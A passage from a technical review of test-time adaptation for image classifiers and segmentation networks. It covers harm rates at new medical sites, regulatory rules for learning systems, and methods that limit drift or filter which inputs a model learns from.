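The frozen model is useful as a fallback because its behaviour doesn't change, so the results of the tests engineers ran before deployment still apply. *Certifiable State Integrity* points out that safety assurance can't rely on those earlier results alone once adaptation has changed the model. It recommends measuring both the gain in current conditions and any loss in conditions where the model had already passed its tests.

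Some resets return to a model that nobody has tested. StableSleep, for example, resets to a running average of the model's adapted parameters. This may undo a sudden failure while keeping what the model has learned, but if the average has itself drifted, the reset restores a damaged model.

The frozen model's tests may not cover the new conditions either. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a network that outlines part of the eye had a Dice score of zero on its new dataset. One that outlines the liver scored 0.089 when moved from CT to MRI. A prostate cancer classifier had an AUROC of 0.708 at its original hospital and 0.479 at the new one. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Rolling back to any of these models would restore known behaviour, but the model would still perform poorly on the new data.

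A safe system needs a minimum standard as well as a comparison with the frozen model. The best adjustment raised the prostate classifier's AUROC to 0.508, which is still close to guessing. Gu and colleagues' software lets a hospital set a minimum score. If no version reaches it, the software stops and reports the failure, and the work has to go to a person or another system.

### Results at new medical sites

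Yu and colleagues' benchmark covers 20 adaptation methods and seven types of medical image. The team sorted the methods into four groups. Every group had a higher mean Dice than the frozen model, but each included methods that did worse than the frozen model on some tasks. The most consistent method, SFDA-FSM, raised Dice by 0.118 on average. It belongs to a group that makes images look more like the training data and, according to the team, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

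Gu and colleagues found a much higher rate of harm when they applied a single label-free method to every transfer. The table shows how many transfers ended up worse than with the frozen model:

| Method | Segmentation, mean Dice | Transfers harmed | Classification, mean AUROC | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.483 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Recomputed statistics | 0.439 | 6 of 10 | 0.787 | 6 of 11 |
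| Tent | 0.457 | 6 of 10 | 0.779 | 7 of 11 |
| SAR | 0.278 | 7 of 10 | not tested | – |
| EATA | 0.277 | 7 of 10 | not tested | – |

The effects of test-time adaptation varied widely. Tent raised the Dice score from 0.383 to 0.707 on one set of eye images but lowered it from 0.449 to 0.131 on brain tumours. SAR, although designed for stability, lowered another eye network's score from 0.744 to zero.

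The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Tent is the only method they share, and many of the others in Yu and colleagues' benchmark were designed for medical images. Gu and colleagues included several transfers that also changed the type of scan, as from CT to MRI, which is a harder shift than moving to a new hospital with similar equipment. They counted every decline, even Tent's drop from 0.792 to 0.791 on prostate images. The segmentation results come from single runs, and slices from one patient could appear in both the adaptation and test images. A harm rate of 60% or 70% is therefore not a general estimate for hospitals. The results are still strong evidence that an operator shouldn't switch on one of these methods at a new site without checking it there.

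### Collecting labels and updating offline

A hospital can also avoid adapting its model during use. It keeps the current model frozen while it collects and labels local cases, trains a new version and tests that version on separate cases. It releases the new version only if it passes, then keeps it fixed until the next release.

Mean Dice in Gu and colleagues' study rose from 0.483 to 0.774 when the team had 20 labelled images per transfer and could train on them. Eight of the ten networks improved and two were unchanged. When the team used the labels only to choose among label-free adaptations, mean Dice reached 0.527, so most of the gain came from training on the labelled images.

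Small labelled sets can still mislead. In one test, an adapted classifier scored higher than the frozen one on 12 labelled chest X-rays, but its AUROC on the test images was 0.617, compared with 0.788 for the frozen one. Over 52 classification decisions, choosing the model with the highest score on the labelled cases caused harm 13 times. Requiring evidence of improvement over the frozen model reduced this to 9. Such a requirement can also block a good update. The adapted version of one spleen segmentation network did much better on the test scans, but it was rejected because it gained only 0.028 on the labelled scans, short of the required 0.05. The network therefore stayed at a Dice of 0.386.

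The main disadvantage is delay. Suppose a site handles 1,000 cases a week and adaptation corrects 8 errors and causes 4, as before. An offline update takes eight weeks to prepare, then corrects 10 errors and causes 1 per 1,000 cases. If all errors are equally bad, adaptation gains 4 a week from the start, and the offline update gains 9 a week from the ninth week. After $T$ weeks the totals are equal when

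$$4T = 9(T - 8)$$

or about 14 weeks. Adaptation does better if the new condition lasts less than that. If new errors are twice as bad, adaptation gains nothing at any point, and the offline update is better whenever the condition outlasts the preparation.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds more widely. A new scanner stays for years, so a hospital has time to label cases and test an update, but fog may lift within hours, and a car driving through it can't wait for an offline release. A site could also use limited adaptation while it collects labels for a permanent fix.

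### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024, has two provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use:

- Article 15(4) concerns feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any remaining loops with suitable measures. The paragraph also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.
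- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change to a learning system and its performance doesn't count as one if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

These rules mostly don't bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, which formally applies from 2 August 2026. But Article 43 has little effect before the later dates, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require providers to have them assessed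 begin only then. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The guidance isn't legally binding, and FDA staff described such plans as fully optional in a January 2025 webinar.

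Such a plan can cover adaptation during use. The FDA's previous edition, from December 2024, explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically (continuous learning). According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should state whether changes will be automatic and whether they will be the same on every device or vary by clinical site or patient.

Neither system of rules fully settles how to treat updates made case by case. The FDA's definition of a plan includes tests with acceptance criteria set in advance. This suits offline updates, where the manufacturer changes the model, tests it and then releases it. A system that adapts to each patient uses the changed model immediately, without first testing it on labelled data. The manufacturer could present the update procedure itself as the planned change and test it on many data streams beforehand, but neither the FDA's definition nor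 Article 43(4) establishes whether that is enough. Article 43(4) also refers to changes in performance that the provider has determined in advance, but a provider that specifies the learning rate still cannot determine how accurate the model will be in conditions nobody has seen.

Article 15(4) refers to outputs that influence the "input for future operations". It is unclear whether this includes pseudo-labels, which alter the model but not the next image, though the danger is the same. Neither article sets a maximum distance from the frozen model, a minimum accuracy or a deadline for a reset.

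Limits on updates would make these rules easier to satisfy, because engineers could test models across the permitted range in advance. Episodic adaptation fits the rules more easily still, because its procedure stays fixed. Continual adaptation is the hardest case. Under the FDA's 2024 text, failing to meet the plan's performance criteria can count as a deviation, which can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction. Without labels, a manufacturer might not know that its device no longer met those criteria.

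## Limiting how far each update can move the model

Engineers can test a model across its permitted range of changes only if the limits on its updates define that range. Many limits restrict which parameters change, or how fast, but not how far the model can move from its frozen version or how much its answers can change.

### Choosing which parameters may change

The most common limit is to adapt only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, as Tent, EATA, SAR and ROID do. Wang and colleagues chose these for Tent because the model's parameters are all that remains of the training data, so changing every parameter could erase what the model learned. A copy of the original scales and shifts takes almost no memory, so the change is easy to undo.

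Another option, common for fine-tuning language models, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, thin matrices of 1,000 × 4 and 4 × 1,000 contain 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. Deleting the thin matrices restores the frozen model exactly. This method limits the directions in which a layer can change but not how far, because the 8,000 numbers can be any size.

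Adapting a small number of parameters can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *DESA-TTA*, Belal, Hollard and colleagues (2026) adapted a network that finds objects in corrupted photographs. The frozen network had an average precision of 34.0, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Their method raised this to 48.5 by adapting 21,000 parameters, while another method adapted 3.93 million and reached 34.9. The methods differ in other ways too, but changing 21,000 parameters was enough to have a large effect. The effect can also be harmful, as when Tent collapsed on long streams while adapting only normalisation layers.

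A limit on trained parameters also leaves the normalisation statistics free to change. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang sorted corrupted ImageNet images by class and recomputed a ResNet-50's normalisation statistics on them. The model's error rose by 13.8 points to 95.8%, although none of its trained parameters changed.

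### Changing no parameters

LAME corrects only the output probabilities and keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so its errors can't accumulate. In the 20-pass test by Hoang and colleagues, its error rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 31.1%, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model.

LAME can still severely harm predictions within a batch. It encourages similar images to have the same label, which works when neighbouring images often show the same class. But a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 62 different classes, so very few images share a class with another. On shuffled ImageNet corruptions, Marsden and colleagues found that LAME raised the error from 82.0% to 93.5% because it tended to predict only a few classes in each batch. On images grouped by class, LAME lowered a vision transformer's error from 60.2% to 36.1%.

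A system can also correct the input. DDA uses an image generator to make each test image look more like the training data, then passes it to the frozen classifier. In tests by Niu and colleagues, this raised a group-normalised network's average accuracy from 30.6% to 35.1%, but lowered it on foggy images from 33.6% to 13.7%, so methods that leave the weights unchanged still need a check on each case. DDA was also much slower than Tent, taking 146,220 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 seconds.

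### Penalising distance from the frozen model

If the weights do change, the simplest way to keep them near their frozen values $\theta_0$ is to add a squared penalty to the adaptation loss $L$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its frozen value with a strength of $2\lambda$ times its displacement. The weight stops moving when this pull balances the gradient $g$ of the adaptation loss, at a distance of $|g|/(2\lambda)$ from the frozen value. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight settles 0.1 away if the gradient holds steady at 0.2, and 1 away if bad images keep the gradient at 2.

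A penalty therefore discourages movement away from the frozen weights, but no choice of $\lambda$ caps the distance unless something else caps the gradient of the adaptation loss. The penalty also has no effect on the first update, because its gradient is zero while the weights are still at their frozen values.

EATA penalises movement more in weights that matter more to the frozen model. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, give the penalty as

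$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}(x_q, \hat y_q)}{\partial \theta_{0,i}}\right)^2$$

EATA computes the importance $\omega_i$ of each weight once, before adaptation. It uses the frozen model to label $Q$ unlabelled images that resemble the training data, then averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss on those labels. For ImageNet, 500 images are enough. The full loss is the entropy of the selected inputs plus $\beta\mathcal{R}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

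Suppose two images give gradients of 3 and −1 for one weight, and 0.1 and −0.1 for another. Averaging the squared gradients gives importances of (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and 0.01, so the second weight can move about 22 times as far as the first for the same penalty. That is reasonable for familiar images, but a weight with little effect on clear photographs may have a large effect on foggy ones, and the penalty barely restricts it.

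This penalty reduces drift, but it doesn't prevent collapse in the worst conditions. The best test of it compares EATA with ETA, the same method without the penalty. On the CCC benchmark, Lim and colleagues found that the penalty raised accuracy by 6.3 points on the easy level and 20.2 points on the medium level. On the hard level, the gain was only half a point, and EATA stayed less accurate than the frozen model. In another test, they repeated four image styles 20 times. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the last, while EATA's stayed between 41% and 42%.

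### Hard bounds and pulling the weights back

A hard bound sets a maximum distance $r$. If an update takes the weights beyond it, the system projects them back onto the boundary:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + r\,\frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\|\theta - \theta_0\|}$$

If the weights may move at most $r = 0.5$ from the frozen weights, an update that ends 0.8 away has its displacement multiplied by 0.625, which brings the distance back to 0.5. This guarantees that the weights stay within $r$ of the frozen weights, however wrong the pseudo-labels are and however long the stream runs.

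The radius $r$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the model can't adapt, and if it is too large, the model can collapse without reaching the boundary. Press and colleagues found that the growth of the weights became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, which suggests that a radius large enough for useful adaptation may also allow collapse.

ROID uses a softer limit. After each update, it mixes a small share $\kappa$ of the frozen weights back in:

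$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \kappa)\,\theta + \kappa\,\theta_0$$

Marsden and colleagues move the adapted weights a fraction $\kappa = 0.01$ of the way back toward the frozen weights. Belal and colleagues prove that such a step gives exactly the weights that minimise half the squared distance to the adapted weights plus $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance to the frozen weights, when $\kappa = \lambda/(1 + \lambda)$.

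If no single update moves the weights by more than $s$, pulling them 1% of the way back to their original values after each update keeps them less than 99$s$ from those values, because at that distance the pull cancels the largest possible step. The effect of each update also halves about every 69 updates, so useful learning from earlier updates fades as quickly as mistakes do.

In practice, pulling the weights back can preserve nearly all the benefit of adaptation. Marsden and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network to blurred images at two learning rates. The higher rate gave 2.8 points less error on blurred images than the lower one, but 6.6 points more on clean images. With the weights pulled back after each update, the higher rate gave 3.2 points less error on blurred images and only 1.3 points more on clean images.

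The benefit depends on the order of the data stream. When images arrived sorted by class, adding this step to a partial version of ROID cut the error from 60.4% to 46.7%. When corruptions and classes were both in random order, it raised the error slightly, from 46.4% to 46.9%.

### Slowing the model with an averaged teacher

The averaged teacher in CoTTA only limits how fast the teacher's weights change. With an update rate of 0.001, the original weights make up $0.999^n$ of the teacher after $n$ updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The rest of the average comes from the student.

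If the student drifts steadily in one direction, the teacher eventually moves at the same speed, 999 updates behind. After the student takes 10,000 equal steps, the teacher has moved a distance of about 9,000 steps. Averaging therefore delays drift but doesn't bound it. ROID's formula looks similar, but it mixes in the frozen weights at every step, so their influence never fades.

The best update rate also varies with the conditions. Belal and colleagues found that a rate of 0.0006 worked best on foggy street scenes and 0.006 on clip art. The original weights' share halves in about 1,155 updates at the slower rate and 115 at the faster one. An operator who doesn't know what conditions to expect can't choose the right rate in advance.

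DESA-TTA sets the teacher's update rate separately for each image. The teacher changes faster when it makes many low-confidence detections, and slower as it moves away from the frozen model. On corrupted photographs, this raised average precision from 39.5 to 43.1. But updating an uncertain teacher faster is risky, because the student that replaces it learned from the same uncertain labels. The supporting theorem shows that faster updates are better if the teacher's error grows and the student's doesn't, but that condition may not hold in practice.

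On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, an ordinary averaged teacher scored 20.3, worse than the frozen model's 22.0. The team attributes this to drift over a longer stream. DESA-TTA, which also pulls the student back towards its frozen weights, scored 27.8.

### Steering updates towards flat regions

Niu and colleagues' SAR looks for weights where small changes have little effect on entropy, by minimising the highest entropy within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

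$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(x;\, \theta + \epsilon)$$

Each update approximates this in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the entropy at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily by $\rho\,g/\|g\|$, the direction in which entropy rises fastest. The usual value of $\rho$ is 0.05.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a step using the second gradient.

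Suppose a model's predictions have equally low entropy at two settings of its weights, but the entropy has a curvature of 100 around the first and 1 around the second. Changing the weights by 0.05 raises the entropy by ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.125 nats at the first setting and by 0.00125 nats at the second. SAR steers the weights toward the flatter setting, where a later bad update of the same size does less harm.

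On images sorted by class, this raised a group-normalised network's average accuracy from 31.7% to 37.0%, after the entropy filter had removed some inputs. Most of the gain came from a few corruptions. Accuracy on fog rose from 2.4% to 49.3%, but on elastic distortion it reached only 9.2%, about half the frozen model's 18.7%.

SAR does not limit the total distance the model can move. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (*COME*, 2024) tested it on a vision transformer with fifteen corruptions in a row. Accuracy fell to 0.1% by the tenth corruption and averaged 30.4%, compared with 39.8% for the frozen model. Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with a different set of transformer weights, and accuracy did not collapse, averaging about 58%. SAR's stability therefore seems to depend on the starting model.

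### Limiting the outputs

Even a strict limit on weights may allow a large change in the answer. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$, where the input $x = (6, 8)$ has length 10. A weight change of (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1, but it moves the score by 0.06 × 6 + 0.08 × 8 = 1. If "truck" was ahead of "bus" by 0.7, a change of 1 in favour of "bus" reverses the answer. A change of (0.08, −0.06) has the same length and leaves the score exactly as it was. In general,

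$$|\Delta w \cdot x| \le \|\Delta w\|\,\|x\|$$

so a distance limit gives only the worst case. In a deep network, changes in one layer pass through all the later ones, and the worst case is usually too large to be useful.

A system can instead compare the adapted model's outputs with the frozen model's. PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' method, adds an anchor loss:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

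Here $p_0$ is the frozen model's probability for each class and $p_\theta$ is the adapted model's. If the frozen model gives 60% to "truck" and 40% to "bus", the anchor loss is lowest, at 0.673 nats, when the adapted model gives the same probabilities. If the adapted model gives 95% and 5% instead, the loss rises to 1.229 nats. Like the distance penalty, the anchor discourages change but doesn't cap it. It also requires running the frozen model on every input, and it pulls the adapted model towards the wrong answer whenever the frozen model is wrong.

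COME limits confidence. It treats a classifier's logits $z_k$ as evidence and reserves some belief for "don't know". With $K$ classes and $S = \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the belief in class $k$ and the uncertainty are

$$b_k = \frac{e^{z_k} - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

For logits of 2 and 1, the ordinary probabilities are 73% and 27%. COME's beliefs are 63% and 17%, and the remaining 20%, $u$, is for "don't know". Training lowers the entropy of these three numbers together and is meant to keep $u$ within $\delta$ of the frozen model's value $u_0$.

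Zhang and colleagues prove that if $u$ stays within that range, the model's confidence in its top class can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-K/(u_0 - \delta)}}$$

This upper bound is valid but very weak when there are many classes. Since $u_0$ is at most 1, the exponent for 1,000 classes is −1,000 or lower, so the bound differs from 100% by less than $10^{-400}$.

COME also doesn't enforce the condition exactly. It removes the part of the gradient that would directly lengthen the vector of logits. The logits (2, 1) can still turn towards (1.58, −1.58), which has the same length and gives a confidence of 96%. Updates for other images can also change the length, because the model uses the same weights for every image.

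In the team's own tests of the approximation, Tent's average accuracy on separate corruptions rose from 52.8% to 61.2% with a vision transformer. Most of the gain came from restricting the length of the logits, which gave 60.9% by itself, while the new entropy formula alone gave 52.7%. On the worst corruption, however, accuracy was 51.7% with both parts and 25.5% with the length restriction alone.

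Limiting changes to a model's weights may not control its confidence. In Tan and colleagues' tests, EATA, which uses such a limit, raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 62.6%, but also raised its calibration error from 7.5% to 14.6%. A revised version, EATA-C, keeps the weight penalty but changes the training objective: it trains a randomly thinned copy of the network to match the full network's predictions, and lowers confidence on images where the two predict different classes. EATA-C reduced calibration error to 5.1% and raised accuracy to 66.7%.

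### Tightening the limits as the model drifts

A fixed limit has to suit both a healthy model and one close to collapse. PeTTA tightens its limits as the model's internal features move away from their original values. For each class $y$, it keeps a running mean $\hat\mu_t^y$ of the features and compares it with the mean $\mu_0^y$ and variances $\Sigma_0^y$ from the training distribution:

$$\gamma_t^y = 1 - \exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu_t^y - \mu_0^y)^\top (\Sigma_0^y)^{-1} (\hat\mu_t^y - \mu_0^y)\right)$$

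The result is 0 when the means match and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages it over the classes predicted in the batch to get $\bar\gamma_t$, then sets the strength of the weight penalty and the teacher's update rate:

$$\lambda_t = \bar\gamma_t\,\lambda_0, \qquad r_t = (1 - \bar\gamma_t)\,r_0$$

Suppose a single feature has an original mean of 5 and a variance of 4. If its mean moves to 6, $\gamma$ is 1 − e^(−0.25) = 0.22. With the team's starting values of 10 for the penalty strength and 0.001 for the teacher's rate, the penalty strength becomes 2.2 and the rate becomes 0.00078. If the mean moves to 9, $\gamma$ is 0.98, the penalty strength is 9.8, and the rate falls to 0.00002, so the teacher nearly stops updating.

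This measure can't distinguish damage to the model from a change in the images, because fog, for example, shifts the features of even a frozen network. It can also saturate, since a network may have hundreds of features, and if 100 of them each move by only a fifth of a standard deviation, $\gamma$ is already 0.98. PeTTA also needs some unlabelled images from the training distribution to compute the original means and variances.

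Hoang and colleagues tested the parts of PeTTA separately. The table gives the average error over 20 passes:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| No penalty or anchor | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed weight penalty | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Output anchor only | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Changing penalty | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Changing penalty and rate | 23.9% | 75.7% |
| Changing penalty and output anchor | 26.2% | 62.0% |
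| All three | 22.8% | 60.5% |

The fixed weight penalty barely helped, and the changing penalty alone failed on ImageNet. The output anchor made a much larger difference, which supports limiting outputs as well as weights. Replacing cosine distance with squared distance in the penalty raised PeTTA's ImageNet error from 60.5% to 70.8%. Adding importance weights like EATA's lowered the error slightly with squared distance, but raised it to 63.8% with cosine distance.

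Even with all three parts, Hoang and colleagues say, regularisation of this kind can't guarantee an end to error accumulation.

DESA-TTA measures the average relative change in the student's adapted weights and pulls them back harder as this change grows. At a 1% change, each update pulls the weights back by 0.07% of their displacement. At a 7% change, the pull is 1.75%, and it can never exceed 3.5%. In tests that also used the variable teacher rate, replacing a constant pull with this rule raised average precision on corrupted photographs from 45.8 to 48.5. Each test stream had only one kind of shift, so these results don't show how the rule handles changing conditions.

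### What the limits cost

Lim and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same network, a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on the shorter stream of 750,000 images and on the three levels of CCC:

| Method | Main limit | Shorter stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No updates | 18.0% | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | Normalisation layers only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
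| EATA | Importance-weighted penalty | 47.8% | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| EATA with COME | Penalty and limited confidence | 44.1% | 46.7% | 36.6% | 0.8% |
| CoTTA | Averaged teacher | 35.5% | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| SAR | Flat regions | 40.4% | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| PeTTA | Limits that tighten with drift | 31.6% | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| ROID | 1% pull towards frozen weights | 48.6% | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

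These methods also differ in their losses, input filters and resets, so most of the gaps don't measure how much a limit alone hurts performance. Comparing EATA with ETA, which lacks only the penalty, isolates the penalty's effect. EATA did better in every column, so the penalty did no visible harm.

PeTTA gives up the most adaptation for stability. It beat the frozen model at all three levels of CCC, including the hard one, but was 17 points behind ROID on the shorter stream. Adding periodic resets left its accuracy almost unchanged at every CCC level, which suggests that its low scores come from cautious updates rather than accumulated errors.

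In Hoang and colleagues' own CCC test, PeTTA's average error over 5.1 million images was 64%, compared with 75% for RDumb, which resets at fixed intervals. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, however, RDumb was more accurate than PeTTA on all three levels. The ranking evidently depends on the details of the test or the implementation.

COME did much worse on these long streams than in its original tests. Adding it to ETA cut accuracy on the easy level from 43.2% to 6.3%, while adding it to EATA, which has a weight penalty, cut accuracy by only 2.8 points. Adding it to ROID gave 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, although ROID normally pulls its weights back after every update. This failure may be partly due to COME replacing a loss that suited the rest of ROID, but it also suggests that a limit that works well with one training objective may fail with another.

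Engineers also have to choose the strength of each limit. Belal and colleagues chose theirs using labelled training images with six kinds of artificial corruption added, then used the same settings on all the test streams. Engineers could do this before deployment, but only for corruptions they can think of and simulate.

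## Deciding which inputs to learn from and when not to adapt

A limit on an update reduces the damage it can do, but doesn't settle whether the update should happen at all. For each input, an adapting system makes three separate decisions:

- whether to trust the prediction or send the input to a person
- whether to learn from the input by letting it change the model
- whether to deploy the adapted model's output or return the frozen model's

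Whether to act on a prediction, learn from the input and keep the resulting update are separate decisions. A confident, correct prediction is safe to act on, but an entropy-based method learns almost nothing from it because the gradient is close to zero. An update that improves the current output can also be worth undoing if it makes later predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues compared two copies of a model on the same later inputs, one that kept its latest update and one that undid it. The update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next.

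### Filtering by entropy

EATA decides which inputs to learn from by their entropy $H(x)$. Each input's loss gets the weight

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tan and colleagues set the threshold $E_0$ to $0.4 \ln C$ for $C$ classes, which is 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 0.5 nats has a weight of 9.6, one at 2.5 nats has a weight of 1.3, and one at 3 nats has no influence. The filter is lenient, since it would accept an image even if the model spread its probability evenly over 15 classes (2.71 nats).

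EATA also skips inputs whose predictions closely resemble the running average of its predictions for inputs it has already used, mainly to save computation. On images with heavy noise, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 33.4% to 49.6%, with the model training on 37,636 of the 50,000 images. When EATA also skipped similar inputs, it trained on only 28,168 images and reached 50.4% accuracy.

Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 times $\ln C$ worked best in the team's tests. A lower threshold excludes too many useful images, while a higher one admits unreliable gradients. When the team cut the threshold to $0.1 \ln C$ to make EATA faster, accuracy on heavy noise was only 39.5%.

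### Confident mistakes

An entropy filter removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident wrong ones. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows this on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds. A classifier trained mostly on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Within the group of images where the classifier did worst, it was least accurate on the quarter with the lowest entropy, which are the images an entropy filter would give the most weight.

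| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% |

EATA lost less than a point overall but 12.5 points in the worst group.

The paper explains the failure with a linear classifier that has two classes, +1 and −1. Let $v(x)$ be the features of an image and $\hat y$ the predicted class. An entropy step moves the weights in the direction $\hat y\,v(x)$. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average features of the two classes in the test stream, the step brings the classes' average scores closer together, and so makes them harder to tell apart, when

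$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(m_+ - m_-) < 0$$

Suppose a classifier uses two features, "waterbird shape" and "water background", and gives each a weight of 3. In the test stream, waterbirds average 0.6 higher than landbirds on shape but 0.4 lower on background, because most of them are now on land. One image has shape 0.9 and background 0.2, and another has shape 0.2 and background 0.9. Both score 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, which gives a 96.4% probability of "waterbird", so their entropy is the same. But multiplying each image's features by the waterbird differences gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.46 for the first image and 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.24 for the second, so adapting on the first helps and adapting on the second harms.

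DeYO, the method proposed in the paper, separates such images by destroying the shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to get $x'$, and measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops:

$$\text{PLPD}(x) = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x')$$

If shuffling removed the shape feature entirely, the first image's probability would fall from 96.4% to 64.6%, and the second's would fall only to 93.7%. DeYO learns from an image only if its entropy is low and the drop is large, and it gives more weight to images with larger drops. The test takes one extra pass through the network.

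DeYO can improve average accuracy, but it is not reliably stable. When images arrived in class order, it raised a group-normalised network's average accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 36.3% for SAR. But on zoom blur it averaged 13.2%, about half the frozen model's 24.9%. On fog it averaged 39.7% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

DeYO also selects many images whose predictions are wrong. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared DeYO's selections with the correct labels. DeYO used about 14% of corrupted ImageNet images, and across four datasets, only 60% to 70% of the images it selected had correct predictions. This is partly because some predictions properly depend on texture or fine detail, which shuffling leaves largely intact.

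DualTTA adds a change of style, meaning properties such as colour and contrast, to a test that removes shape from the input. A prediction that survives the style change but not the loss of shape is probably right, so DualTTA lowers its entropy. If a prediction survives the loss of shape but not the style change, DualTTA raises its entropy to weaken a likely mistake. The method therefore learns from more of the stream, but if it misjudges a correct prediction, training pushes the model away from the right answer.

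A different approach is to disturb the classifier instead of the image. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, add random noise to the network's last layer many times and measure how much the resulting predictions $p^{(k)}$ disagree:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\!\left(p^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. If every disturbed classifier gives an image a 60% probability of "truck" and 40% of "bus", the two terms are equal and the result is zero. If half of them give "truck" 95% and the other half give it 25%, the average is still 60%, but the result is 0.673 − 0.380 = 0.293 nats. MIRA gives unstable predictions like these less weight, and also favours confident ones.

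Adding MIRA to EATA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 40.0% to 43.2%. But in a separate test with Tent and a smaller network, most of the gain came from minimising the entropy of the disturbed predictions, which alone gave 36.4% accuracy. Weighting the inputs as well raised this to 37.0%. Doubling Tent's loss gave 36.6%, though with a higher calibration error (7.3% compared with 4.4%).

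### When confidence stops being a warning sign

To decide which predictions to trust, a system usually sets a minimum confidence, but entropy minimisation inflates confidence and so undermines this check. Tan and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration error for a ResNet-50 on a long stream of corrupted images:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 17.9% | 12.6% |
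| Recomputed statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% |

Recomputing the normalisation statistics improved both accuracy and calibration. EATA added another 14.7 points of accuracy, but its calibration error was more than five times as high.

Rising confidence also weakens the filter that decides which inputs to learn from, because EATA computes entropy with the adapted model. If the model gives an image's top class a probability of 65% and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, the entropy is 3.06 nats and EATA rejects the image. If updates on other images raise that probability to 70%, the entropy falls to 2.68 nats and EATA accepts the image, even though there is no new evidence that the predicted label is right.

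Part of the damage from adaptation can come from training on one prediction and using another. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text that a vision-language model compares with an image. Some versions adjust this text to lower the entropy of a combined prediction for altered copies of the image, then predict from the original image. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) links this mismatch to poor calibration.

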